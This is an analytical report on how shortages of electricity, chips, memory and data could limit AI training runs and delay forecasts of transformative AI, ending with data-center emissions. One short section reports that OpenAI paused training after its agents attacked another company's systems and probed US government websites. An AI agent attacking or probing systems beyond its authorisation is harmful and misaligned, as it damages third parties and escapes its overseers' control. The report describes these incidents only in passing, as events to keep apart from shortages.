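| Data, including images and video | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² | 3.5×10³⁰ |
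| Communication delay | set by current chip networks | 3×10³⁰ to 1×10³² | 1.7×10³¹ |

Buying more chips doesn't remove the communication delay. A model processes each batch of text one layer at a time, then works back through the layers to adjust its parameters, and the chips have to exchange results as it does so. At 60 million tokens per batch, a run on 500 trillion tokens takes about 8.3 million batches. To finish in nine months, the chips must process each batch in 2.8 seconds. A run on ten times as much text would leave them 0.28 seconds, and the larger model it trains would probably need more time per batch. Developers can use larger batches, but beyond a certain size the extra text in each batch helps less and less. This limit only affects runs at least 15 times larger than the trend predicts for 2030, so forecasters can ignore it for this decade.

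If training runs keep growing fourfold a year, they will reach about 2×10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's training run. Epoch AI concluded that a run this large would probably be feasible and that power would bind first, followed by chips. That conclusion depends on developers being able to spread a run over several sites.

It also depends on images and video adding to the supply of data. Usable text alone would support only about 5×10²⁸ FLOP, which would make data the tightest limit. Better methods for repeating text might raise this to about 2×10²⁹ FLOP, so data would probably bind first only if those methods and the other substitutes for new text fell short.

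### The chance that every input is sufficient

The usual error in combining estimates is to find that each input will probably be sufficient and conclude that the training run will probably be possible. Suppose power, chips and data each have an 80% chance of being sufficient. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them are sufficient is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%

Suppose data, chips and electricity each have an 80% chance of being sufficient. The chance that all three are sufficient is about 51% if they are independent, and 80% if they move together, so that either all three are sufficient or none is. The true figure is probably in between, because chips and electricity both depend on how much investors are willing to spend, while the amount of text on the internet doesn't. If chips and electricity move together completely and data is independent of both, the chance is 0.8 ×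 0.8 = 64%.

The same method works for Epoch AI's ranges if we assume that each range has an 80% chance of containing the true value and that the possible values follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP then has a 50% chance of having enough power, 80% of having enough chips and 82% of having enough data. If these are independent, the chance of having enough of all three is about a third.

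That is probably too pessimistic. Epoch AI described its supply estimates as conservative, and they leave out new power plants that a developer could pay for. Raising the chance for power to 80% brings the total back to about 52%.

Under the same assumptions, power is the tightest of the three limits about 60% of the time, and chips and data about 20% each. Power was the best single guess in 2024, but there was a large chance that something else would bind first.

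### Signs of each shortage

Each kind of shortage should leave different evidence, though most of the signs have other possible causes.

| Binding limit | Signs | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Chips sit in storage, waiting for power | Unfinished buildings, or companies taking delivery early |
| Chips | Data centers have power but not enough chips, and memory prices rise | A gap between chip generations |
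| Data | Each increase in compute brings a smaller improvement | Weaker methods, or tests that models have nearly mastered |
| Money | Companies cancel orders and chip prices fall | Weaker demand for AI |

Chip rental prices are easy to find, but they cover both the chip and the powered building that houses it, so they rise when either is scarce and don't show which one is. Memory prices are more useful, because a company with nowhere to plug in more chips has less reason to bid for memory. Memory prices can still respond late, since companies order chips long before they install them.

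### What the signs showed from 2024 to 2026

Chips ran short first, initially because of packaging and then because of memory. By May 2026, memory made up nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In June, eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) described memory and packaging shortages that affected cloud prices and companies' access to chips. Micron has contracted more than 75% of its deliveries for fiscal 2027, and AMD's chief executive has said that demand exceeds supply, according to Fakti's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*.

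Signs of a power shortage became stronger in autumn 2026. Singh (2026), in *What are dark GPUs*, describes a Business Insider report, based on internal Amazon emails, that Amazon was keeping some Nvidia server racks in warehouses until it had the power to run them. The company expected about $5 billion worth of racks in August and about $3 billion worth every month after that.

This is direct evidence of a shortage, but a fairly small one. Deliveries from August to October would come to about $11 billion. Companies were spending nearly $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centers, or about $250 billion in three months. Even if Amazon stored everything delivered in those months, it would be about 4% of that spending, although a larger percentage of spending on chips alone.

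More chips may end up in storage because too few data centers are ready to use them. Oracle issued a force majeure notice for its Project Jupiter data center in New Mexico after regulators blocked the gas pipeline that was to supply it, according to The Week's *Data centers*. The article also quotes a Bloomberg columnist who warned that AI companies could have too many chips and too few working data centers. Sam Altman told chipmakers that several of them were counting on orders from the same few customers, who can open new data centers only so fast, Fakti reports. If he is right, memory prices should fall while chips pile up in warehouses, but memory was still scarce as of late 2026.

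The largest data centers have kept getting more power. The record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is slightly faster than the 2.1-fold yearly growth Epoch AI projected for frontier AI's power demand. Epoch AI put the largest known site, which Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1.1 GW. If the record kept growing 2.3-fold a year, it would pass 5 GW less than two years after that estimate.

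There was little sign of a general data shortage in 2026, since the loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own code fell faster that year than before. There was also no sign that any limit was slowing growth in the size of training runs by 2025. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released that year, while fourfold growth from Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 would have given only 1.6×10²⁶. Developers have disclosed too little since then to check 2026 in the same way.

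The binding limit has moved mostly within the chip supply chain, from packaging to memory, though power is now the limit at some sites. Chips and power can both be binding at the same time in different places. For example, Amazon may lack power in one region while another company has an empty data center and is waiting for chips.

This doesn't refute the 2024 ranking, which was about 2030, but the newer estimates in the previous two sections weaken it. The table below converts those estimates into training run sizes, with 6 GW equal to 2×10²⁹ FLOP. It assumes the largest developer has a fifth of the world's chips or a third of US AI power, and uses a third of either share for training. The two shares are roughly equivalent, since Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States.

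| Case | Largest run with available chips (FLOP) | Largest run with available power (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1.1×10²⁹ (new capacity grows 1.5-fold a year) | 1.0×10²⁹ (EPRI, low) |
| Middle | 2.5×10²⁹ (2-fold) | 2.4×10²⁹ (EPRI, medium) |
| Fast | 5.0×10²⁹ (2.5-fold) | 4.3×10²⁹ (Rystad Energy) |

In the 2024 comparison, chips would have allowed a training run more than three times as large as power would. That margin has disappeared, because forecasts of data center power have risen and the memory shortage makes slower growth in chips more plausible. The near match in each row is partly luck, and the uncertainty in either column is much larger than the difference between the columns. Chips seem likely to be the main limit through 2027, while memory is scarce. Around 2030, chips and power seem about equally likely to bind first.

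### How companies ration scarce compute

A company short of compute has to divide what it has among training, experiments and inference. The final training run takes a minority of the compute developers use for research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, which covers only three developers: OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. If the finding holds more widely, a developer can protect its largest run for some time by cutting experiments, though its methods would then improve more slowly.

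The most visible rationing in 2026 was of inference. In late March, according to Scientific American, some of Anthropic's heaviest users reported reaching their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers that they would reach their limits faster during peak hours, and stopped some outside tools from using its flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, while use of its coding assistant surged. Lennart Heim told the magazine that companies currently prefer usage limits to higher prices because limits let everyone keep using the product, but he expects prices to rise eventually.

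Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text the world's chips could produce. It assumes that all the GB200 and GB300 chips Nvidia sold by the end of 2025 run Kimi K2.6, a publicly available model with a trillion parameters. Long requests, such as those from coding agents, reduce output considerably, because for every new token the chips have to read stored information about all the earlier ones from memory.

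Capacity was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens that Google and other companies processed was growing about tenfold. To estimate the level of demand, Epoch AI asked what would happen if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. That gave 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second. The gap between the two growth rates gives a rough date for when demand would exceed capacity:

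| Input tokens per request | Capacity at the end of 2025 (output tokens per second) | Years until shortage, low demand | Years until shortage, high demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 0.8 | already short |

These chips made up only about 40% of the world's computing power, so the capacity figures are too low. But the estimate doesn't subtract any compute for research and development. If research and development uses 60% of all compute, the two errors roughly cancel.

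The tenfold growth in demand is the least reliable figure. Companies processed all those tokens even though their capacity to run a model of fixed size grew much more slowly, so they must have used smaller or more efficient models, or had spare capacity. Demand for large models at a constant price may therefore have grown much less than tenfold. Epoch AI acknowledges that its proxies are imperfect.

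Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that agentic inference capacity was growing 4.6-fold a year, which also makes the shortage look less severe. If capacity for the longest requests in the table grew at that rate, it would meet the low estimate of demand for 1.2 years instead of 0.8, which is still only until early 2027. Demand growing tenfold a year would overtake capacity in every row within six years.

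A shortage like this raises the price of the largest models and pushes ordinary users toward smaller ones. It doesn't necessarily slow research, because the company decides which uses to cut. But research now needs more inference too. Epoch AI reported in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Use can't keep growing that fast for long, since it would increase 4,096-fold in a year, but the growth so far means developers' own staff increasingly compete with customers for the same chips.

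### How much more compute the leading developers could take

One reason to doubt that a chip shortage will slow AI is that the leading developers use only a minority of the world's supply. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Anthropic probably had at least 1 million, and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. Including the AI labs inside Google and Meta, the total was probably still under half.

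AI developers can get a larger share of available computing capacity by outbidding other users, and they are doing so. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The largest cloud companies' spending on data centers and equipment was growing only about 70% a year. Chips that are already installed have a power supply, so taking over existing capacity eases both the chip and electricity limits.

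However, a developer can get this boost from a larger share of world compute only once. If one developer raised its share from 12.5% to 40%, it could train a model with 3.2 times as much compute, equal to about ten months of growth at the fourfold annual trend. Several developers can't all reach 40%, and some deals only move chips from one leading developer to another. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, but those chips were already part of the 20% to 30%.

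The rest of the compute is also in use. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. They use some of it to choose the posts and advertisements people see online, which earns a lot of money, and some to run other companies' AI models. They will give up these uses only for a high enough price.

If the leading developers got a larger share of chips, they could therefore keep their training runs growing on trend for a year or so after growth in chip supply slows. This would do less to prevent a shortage of inference capacity, because moving chips between companies doesn't increase the total amount of AI work they can do.

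### Safety pauses that look like shortages

OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 were safety decisions. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked another company's systems. In September, the Associated Press reported another pause, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites. The company said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

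Such a pause looks the same as a shortage to someone who tracks only the dates of training runs and model releases. A forecaster should record the length of each pause separately and leave it out when estimating how fast the supply of chips or power allows training to grow. A long pause could also hide a real shortage, because a company that isn't training needs less compute.

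## Turning a shortage into years of delay

A forecaster who wants to predict when transformative AI will arrive from growth rates for data, chips and power must also guess how much growth transformative AI needs. Forecasters usually measure that growth in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better methods.

### The formula

Suppose transformative AI needs G times the effective compute of today's best models. If physical compute grows c-fold a year and better methods add a further factor of a each year, then:

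years needed = log(G) / log(c × a)

The delay is how much longer it takes to close the gap with the shortage than without it. If compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, closing a 10,000-fold gap takes log(10,000) / log(12), or 3.7 years. The table repeats the calculation for other gaps and growth rates. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Gap in effective compute | Compute 4×, methods 3× | Compute 1.4×, methods 3× | Compute 1.4×, methods 1.5× |
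|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 years | 1.6 years | 3.1 years |
| 10,000 | 3.7 years | 6.4 years | 12.4 years |
| 1,000,000 | 5.6 years | 9.6 years | 18.6 years |

In the first column, compute grows at about its recent trend. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the trend at fivefold, which would shorten 3.7 years to 3.4.) In the second column, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, because companies have stopped increasing their spending. In the third column, scarce compute also slows research into better methods.

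Slower compute alone adds 2.7 years for a gap of 10,000 but only 0.7 years for a gap of 10. If progress in methods slows too, the delays are 8.7 and 2.2 years. The delay is proportional to the logarithm of the gap, so it is always four times as long for 10,000 as for 10. Nobody knows the size of the gap, so any single estimate of the delay depends on an assumed gap.

The formula estimates only when a capable enough model is trained. Running enough copies of it to change the economy takes more chips and power, and possibly more time.

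### Growth rates for each kind of shortage

The chip and power shortages that look plausible for 2030 are much milder than the 1.4-fold case. In the slow case from the previous section, the largest run in 2030 uses 1.0×10²⁹ FLOP. That is 200 times the 5×10²⁶ FLOP that xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025, or growth of 2.9-fold a year. In the middle case, growth is 3.4-fold a year.

If compute grows 2.9-fold a year and methods keep improving threefold a year, closing a 10,000-fold gap takes 4.3 years instead of 3.7. If improvement in methods slows in proportion to compute growth, it takes 4.8 years. A physical shortage of this size therefore adds roughly six months to a year. Delays of many years require something worse, such as a collapse in spending or limits that tighten after 2030.

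A data shortage instead reduces how much each extra chip helps. On the corrected scaling formula, 100 times Chinchilla's compute with no new text lowers the loss about as much as 20 times the compute would if the text grew too. Over that range, fourfold growth in compute has about the same effect as 2.5-fold growth with growing text. Beyond it, further compute helps less and less. Without new text, even unlimited compute would lower the loss only about as much as 60 times Chinchilla's compute would with growing text, and developers would have to close the rest of the gap with better methods or substitutes for text.

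### When the shortage starts and how long it lasts

The table assumes that growth slows immediately and stays slow. If a shortage ends before AI reaches the threshold and growth then returns to trend, the delay depends on the length of the shortage and no longer on the gap:

delay = length of shortage × (1 − log(slow growth) / log(normal growth))

If compute grows 1.4-fold a year for three years while methods still improve threefold a year, the delay is 3 × (1 − log(4.2) / log(12)) = 1.3 years. If methods also slow to 1.5-fold a year, the delay is 2.1 years. Either delay could be shorter if growth is faster than normal afterwards.

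A shortage that starts later also causes less delay. If growth stays on trend for two more years, effective compute rises 144-fold before the shortage begins, which is more than enough to close a gap of 10. For a gap of 10,000, the delay falls from 2.7 years to 1.2 if only compute slows, and from 8.7 to 4.0 if methods slow too. For a gap of a million, the delays with the later start are 2.6 and 8.4 years, respectively.

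One way to handle the unknown gap is to give each possible size a probability. If the three gaps in the table are equally likely and the slowdown starts in two years, the average delay is 1.3 years when only compute slows and 4.1 years when both do. The spread is worth reporting alongside the average, since this example has a one-in-three chance of no delay.

### The argument from lead times

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth in compute would slow even without a shortage of any particular input. Investors can't be sure of the returns, it reasoned, so they won't pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. They are more likely to fund a tenfold expansion, see what it earns, and then decide on the next. But each expansion takes longer to build than the last. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but needs about half a year to buy tens of thousands, and at the largest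 scale has to wait for new chip factories.

Epoch AI estimated from these lead times that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. If that trend continued, a company would have a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030, but Epoch AI calculated that longer lead times would delay this until about 2035.

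The first date is roughly right. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, which takes 5.3 years at 2.2-fold a year. The second date doesn't follow from the stated assumption. A 67-fold increase is only 1.8 tenfold steps, so adding one year per step adds 1.8 years, and the cluster would arrive in about 2032.

| Added wait per tenfold increase | Delay to a trillion-dollar cluster |
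|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.6 years |
| 8 months | 1.2 years |
| 1 year | 1.8 years |
| 1.5 years | 2.7 years |
| 2.7 years | 5 years |

The table includes the first two rows because Epoch AI is inconsistent about the added wait. Near the end of the article, it says lead times might increase by "4 months instead of 8 months" per tenfold step, as if eight months had been its main estimate. The fourth row comes from Epoch AI's list of lead times, which rise from one or two years for a $3 billion investment to four or five years for $300 billion, an increase of about three years over two tenfold steps.

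None of these calculations gives a delay close to five years, and the evidence better supports one to three. It is possible to get close to five by counting the 4.5 tenfold steps from $30 million, the scale at which lead times were still close to zero, to $1 trillion. But OpenAI had already completed more than half of those steps, so its growth rate already includes any delay they caused.

Epoch AI applied the argument to a company's total compute, and expected training runs to keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two as developers moved more of their compute into training. It also acknowledged that companies can build faster than the usual lead times. xAI built the first phase of its Colossus data center in 122 days, and a company can apply for permits before it has the money. The slowdown had not appeared by 2026, when OpenAI's spending on compute was growing about threefold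 a year. At that rate, a company that spent $15 billion in 2025 would reach $1 trillion in 2029.

### If spending stops growing

Forecasts of the longest slowdowns depend on limits to spending. They start from the growth in computing power used for the largest training runs, which has been roughly 3.55-fold a year since GPT-4 in 2022. If that rate lasts until 2028, the largest run will have grown 2,000-fold in six years. Most of the growth comes from spending, because computing power per dollar improves only about 1.4-fold a year. The largest training system would cost around $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, and investors may not fund the 2030 system unless AI is earning far more by then.

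If spending levels off in 2028, compute grows only as fast as it gets cheaper, by a factor of 1.4 a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase then takes log(2,000) / log(1.4) = 22.6 years, until about 2050.

This is a date for physical compute. It isn't a date for transformative AI, and it moves a good deal when the assumptions change:

- If spending keeps growing 10% a year, the second 2,000-fold increase arrives around 2046.
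- Suppose better methods count as well. At threefold a year, effective compute grows about 1.5 million-fold between 2022 and 2028. Repeating that takes until about 2038 if methods keep their pace, or 2047 if they slow to 1.5-fold.
- Chip sales pay for much of the research that makes chips cheaper. If spending stalls, the 1.4-fold rate could fall too, which would push all these dates back.

The argument also applies only if AI has disappointed investors. Epoch AI noted that AI companies' revenue had been tripling every year, which would take it past hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. If revenue keeps growing at that rate, a $770 billion system is expensive but possible. A forecaster should therefore treat the 2050 date as one scenario and multiply its delay by the probability that spending stalls.

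### How fast methods improve

The delay depends as much on the rate of algorithmic progress as on the rate of growth in compute, and researchers' estimates of algorithmic progress differ by more than a factor of ten. Each figure below is the factor by which the compute needed for a given level of performance falls in a year.

- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates about 1.6 when the amount of data and the size of the model stay fixed.
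- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6.
- Whitfill and colleagues got their figure of 3.5 from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Their 95% interval runs from about 1.9 to 37.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares later models with Meta's first two Llama families and finds 4 to 8.
- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 50.
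- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* expects about 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach leaves out gains from better data, while Epoch AI tries to count all gains, including those from training after pretraining. MIRI's figure measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. The formula should use the rate of progress at the frontier, which may be slower.

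The rest of the spread comes from limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions. Companies have mostly stopped publishing how much compute they use. One researcher assumed in an earlier study that every company's methods were equally good at any given time. Writing for Epoch AI, he now accepts that correcting for this could cut his estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

The table shows what the disagreement does to a gap of 10,000.

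| Yearly gain from methods | Years with compute growing 4× | Years with compute growing 1.4× | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 5.0 | 11.4 | 6.5 |
| 3× | 3.7 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| 10× | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| 20× | 2.1 | 2.8 | 0.7 |

A compute shortage matters less when algorithms improve faster. The table exaggerates this effect if the forecaster estimated the gap from past progress, for example by assuming that transformative AI needs as much improvement as the last four years brought. If algorithms improved faster over those years, the gap in effective compute is also larger. With the gap defined this way, the delay is 5.2 years if algorithms improve 1.6-fold a year and 1.6 years if they improve tenfold.

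### Whether better methods need more compute

All of these calculations treat the gain from better methods as a separate number that the forecaster can choose. But if better methods depend on growing compute, a shortage slows progress in methods as well as growth in compute. This could happen in two ways.

First, some improvements only help in large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing improvements one at a time from a small modern model. Most gave less than a twofold gain. The improvements also overlapped, so together they gave a 7.9-fold gain rather than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

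They then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced after 2017. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a fairly easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the compute of 2023 and got a total efficiency gain of about 3,400-fold since the LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from switching to the transformer and to Chinchilla's balance between data and parameters, two changes that help more in larger training runs.

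If that is right, much of the apparently steady invention comes from a few old ideas that help more as training runs get larger, and those gains would stop growing when compute did. But Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate about a millionfold, from LSTM experiments that used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP to runs of about 10²³. They also didn't test better data or later stages of training. Epoch AI notes that models improved in the year before its article without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

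A shortage could also change which methods researchers look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected to have more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for methods that work in runs of a fixed size, though nobody knows how much they would find.

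The second way, which Whitfill and colleagues assume, is that researchers need compute for the experiments behind new methods. In their model, progress in methods slows in proportion to growth in compute. Applied to the first table, the model reduces the gain from methods from threefold to 1.3-fold when compute growth falls from fourfold to 1.4-fold. A gap of 10,000 then takes 15.3 years to close. It would take 6.4 years if methods kept improving threefold, so the assumption adds almost nine years.

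Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which human researchers contribute as well as experiments. This made little difference, as halving the growth in compute still cut the growth in task length by about 45%, instead of 50%. The results depended much more on the main forecast's assumption that each increase in compute brings the same benefit. Their data show some signs that the benefit shrinks, and allowing for this lengthened the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven.

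The evidence supports partial dependence better than full dependence or none. If compute grows 1.4-fold a year, it seems reasonable to assume that better methods multiply that gain by a further 1.5 to 3 each year. At those rates, a 10,000-fold gap would take 6 to 12 years to close.

### Whether AI researchers can replace experiments

AI systems now do some AI research. If they could make up for scarce experiments by choosing them more carefully, a compute shortage would delay progress much less. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily researchers and compute can replace each other.

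Economists call this the elasticity of substitution. If it is above one, a company can keep making progress by adding more of either input, but if it is below one, the scarcer input limits how far progress can go. Suppose researchers and compute start out equally important, and AI multiplies the number of researchers by 1,000 while compute stays the same. With an elasticity of 2.6, total research effort rises about 330-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it doesn't even double, and with an elasticity of zero, it doesn't rise at all.

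As compute became cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted their spending heavily from staff toward compute. From this shift, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution between compute and staff of 2.58. But the experiments that matter may have to be nearly as large as the leading models, which kept growing. When Whitfill and Wu counted the near-frontier experiments a company could afford instead of its raw compute, the elasticity was about zero.

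The two results imply opposite things about a shortage, and the data aren't good enough to show which is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third as large as training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. The size of the ratio wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant, but there is no reason to think it did.

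Cunningham and colleagues take a different approach. They ask when AI progress would speed up by itself, with no growth in staff or chips. In their model, that happens when three numbers multiply to more than one:

1. How much methods improve for a given increase in research effort. They use 1, because both have been growing about threefold a year.
2. How much research effort rises when models become one point better on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests.
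3. How many points models gain from better methods. They use 6.5.

The second number therefore has to be above 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Anthropic staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is probably too high, but used it to estimate the second number. Models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

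This result supports the view that chips will remain the limiting factor less strongly than it seems to, because the threshold depends on the same disputed rate of algorithmic progress. If methods improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, and research effort still grows threefold, the first number rises from 1 to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. But if the productivity gain is twofold instead of fourfold, the estimate drops to about 4%, which is below both thresholds.

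Cunningham and colleagues think the 9% figure has been rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues also list scarce compute first among the reasons that progress might not accelerate, since more AI researchers may need to run more experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI could take over research work from people, but leaves shortages of compute for training and experiments to future research, so its conditions for runaway progress aren't evidence that scarce chips don't matter.

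### The case that the limits come too late

The best argument against expecting a long delay is that AI could reach the threshold before any shortage slows it. Two more years of progress at the trend rate would close any gap smaller than 144-fold, or smaller than 1,600-fold if methods are improving tenfold a year. Progress has also been speeding up. The loss on OpenAI's own code fell about seven times as fast after early 2026 as in the years before.

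AI could also help remove the limits. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and power plants. Epoch AI suggests that robots might speed up construction and AI might improve project designs, though it calls this very speculative.

The usual reply is that a new fab still takes four to five years and a new power line about ten. If a very capable system arrived at the end of 2028 and halved the time for a new fab, the fab would still not open until early 2031. Some of the delay also has nothing to do with engineering. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026, which better designs wouldn't have prevented.

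This reply is a strong objection to the idea that AI will quickly build its way out of a shortage. It doesn't answer the first argument, because a system that has already crossed the threshold was trained without the new fab. It also doesn't apply to better software, which runs on chips that companies already own. In that case, the shortage would mostly affect how quickly the technology spreads, and the economy would change only as fast as construction allowed.

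### What forecasters' dates assume

Forecasts that are often compared describe different events and allow for shortages in different ways. Whitfill and Wu mention two influential essays by former OpenAI researchers, *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, which predict that AI will improve itself until it far exceeds human abilities. Cunningham and colleagues report an August 2025 METR survey and a forecast by Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark.

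| Forecast | Event | Date or probability | How a shortage enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Superintelligence | 2027 | Depends on AI research speeding itself up |
| *Situational Awareness* | Superintelligence | by the end of the decade | Same |
| Clark | An AI that can build its own successor | 60% by the end of 2028 | Not separated out in a single probability |
| METR survey | Effective compute grows three times as fast | by 2029: experts 20%, superforecasters 8% | Implicit, since effective compute includes chips |
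| Whitfill and colleagues | Month-long software tasks, 50% reliability | 2033 instead of 2029 | Modeled through slower spending on compute |
| Epoch AI | General AI | no date | Models data, chips, power and investment |

Epoch AI's 2025 report, the most detailed work on physical limits, gives no date because the gap that most affects the formula's result is unknown, and because general AI may also need methods that nobody has found. Whitfill and colleagues avoid this problem by forecasting a measurable milestone, a model that succeeds at month-long software tasks half the time. But such a model could be far from transforming the economy or already close to it.

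The earliest forecast dates rely most on AI speeding up its own research, so they would move most if AI researchers turn out to need more experiments, as in Whitfill and Wu's second result. A forecaster who accepts the first result has much less reason to adjust those dates.

A common mistake is to add a delay to a date that already includes one. Adding the delay from the formula is reasonable if a forecast extends past trends, but it counts the same shortage twice if the forecast assumes slower growth in compute, as the 2033 date does. With survey answers, it's usually impossible to tell which kind of forecast was given, because people rarely say what they assumed about chips and power. It is safer to ask them for two dates, one with compute growing on trend and one with a specified slowdown, and use the difference as the delay.

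## What an electricity shortage does to emissions and clean energy

If a shortage of electricity limits AI, developers will take whatever power they can get soonest. In the United States, they have mostly planned to use natural gas. The effect on the climate depends on how many data centers still open, what powers them, and how long their power plants keep running after the shortage ends.

### How much electricity data centers use

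Data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) by the International Energy Agency (IEA), whose figures are the most widely used. That was 1.7% of world demand, which was 28,200 terawatt-hours according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030 as data centres, EVs*.

In April 2026 the IEA projected that data centers would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. Its November report puts the figure at 1,000, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). That would be 3% of world demand, and data centers would account for about a tenth of the growth in demand from 2025 to 2030. In 2025 the IEA projected that they would account for nearly half of the growth in the United States.

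These projections already allow for some shortage, because the IEA lowered its outlook to reflect bottlenecks in chip packaging, memory and power equipment.

The IEA expects data centers' emissions to rise 70% by 2030, according to Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion as data centre carbon emissions projected to*. Their electricity use would roughly double, so emissions per unit of electricity would fall by about 15%. Carbon Brief's *Five charts that put data centre energy use and emissions into context* reports an earlier IEA projection in which data centers' share of world CO2 emissions rises from 0.5% in 2024 to 1% in 2030, or 1.4% with faster growth.

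Data centers' electricity sources differ greatly by region. The IEA expects that by 2030 gas will supply about 60% of their electricity in the United States, coal about half in China, and renewables nearly 70% in the European Union.

### The emissions of one gigawatt

A data center that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (1 GW × 8,760 hours). Burning natural gas releases about 0.2 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour of heat. A plant that turns half of that heat into electricity emits about 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour of electricity, while a simpler on-site turbine that converts 36% emits about 0.55.

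| Source | Tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour | Million tonnes a year for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient gas plant | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| Simpler on-site turbines | 0.55 | 4.8 |
| Coal plant | about 1 | 8.8 |

The IEA assumes on-site turbines are 40% efficient, which gives 4.4 million tonnes. These figures exclude methane leaks from gas wells and pipelines. Data centers also rarely draw full power. The large ones EPRI examined used an average of 75% of their grid connection's capacity, and at that level the two gas figures would fall to 2.6 and 3.6 million tonnes.

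Multiplying planned gas capacity by these figures gives results that are far too high. Developers plan about 180 GW of gas plants for US data centers, according to Common Dreams' *Driven by US and China, Planet-Heating Emissions From Data Centers Set to*. If those plants ran all year, they would generate nearly 1,600 terawatt-hours, far more than the IEA expects all the world's data centers to use in 2030. Many of these plants will never be built, and some of the turbines installed will be spares. The IEA calculates that a 1 GW data center relying on its own turbines needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of them to cover breakdowns and maintenance.

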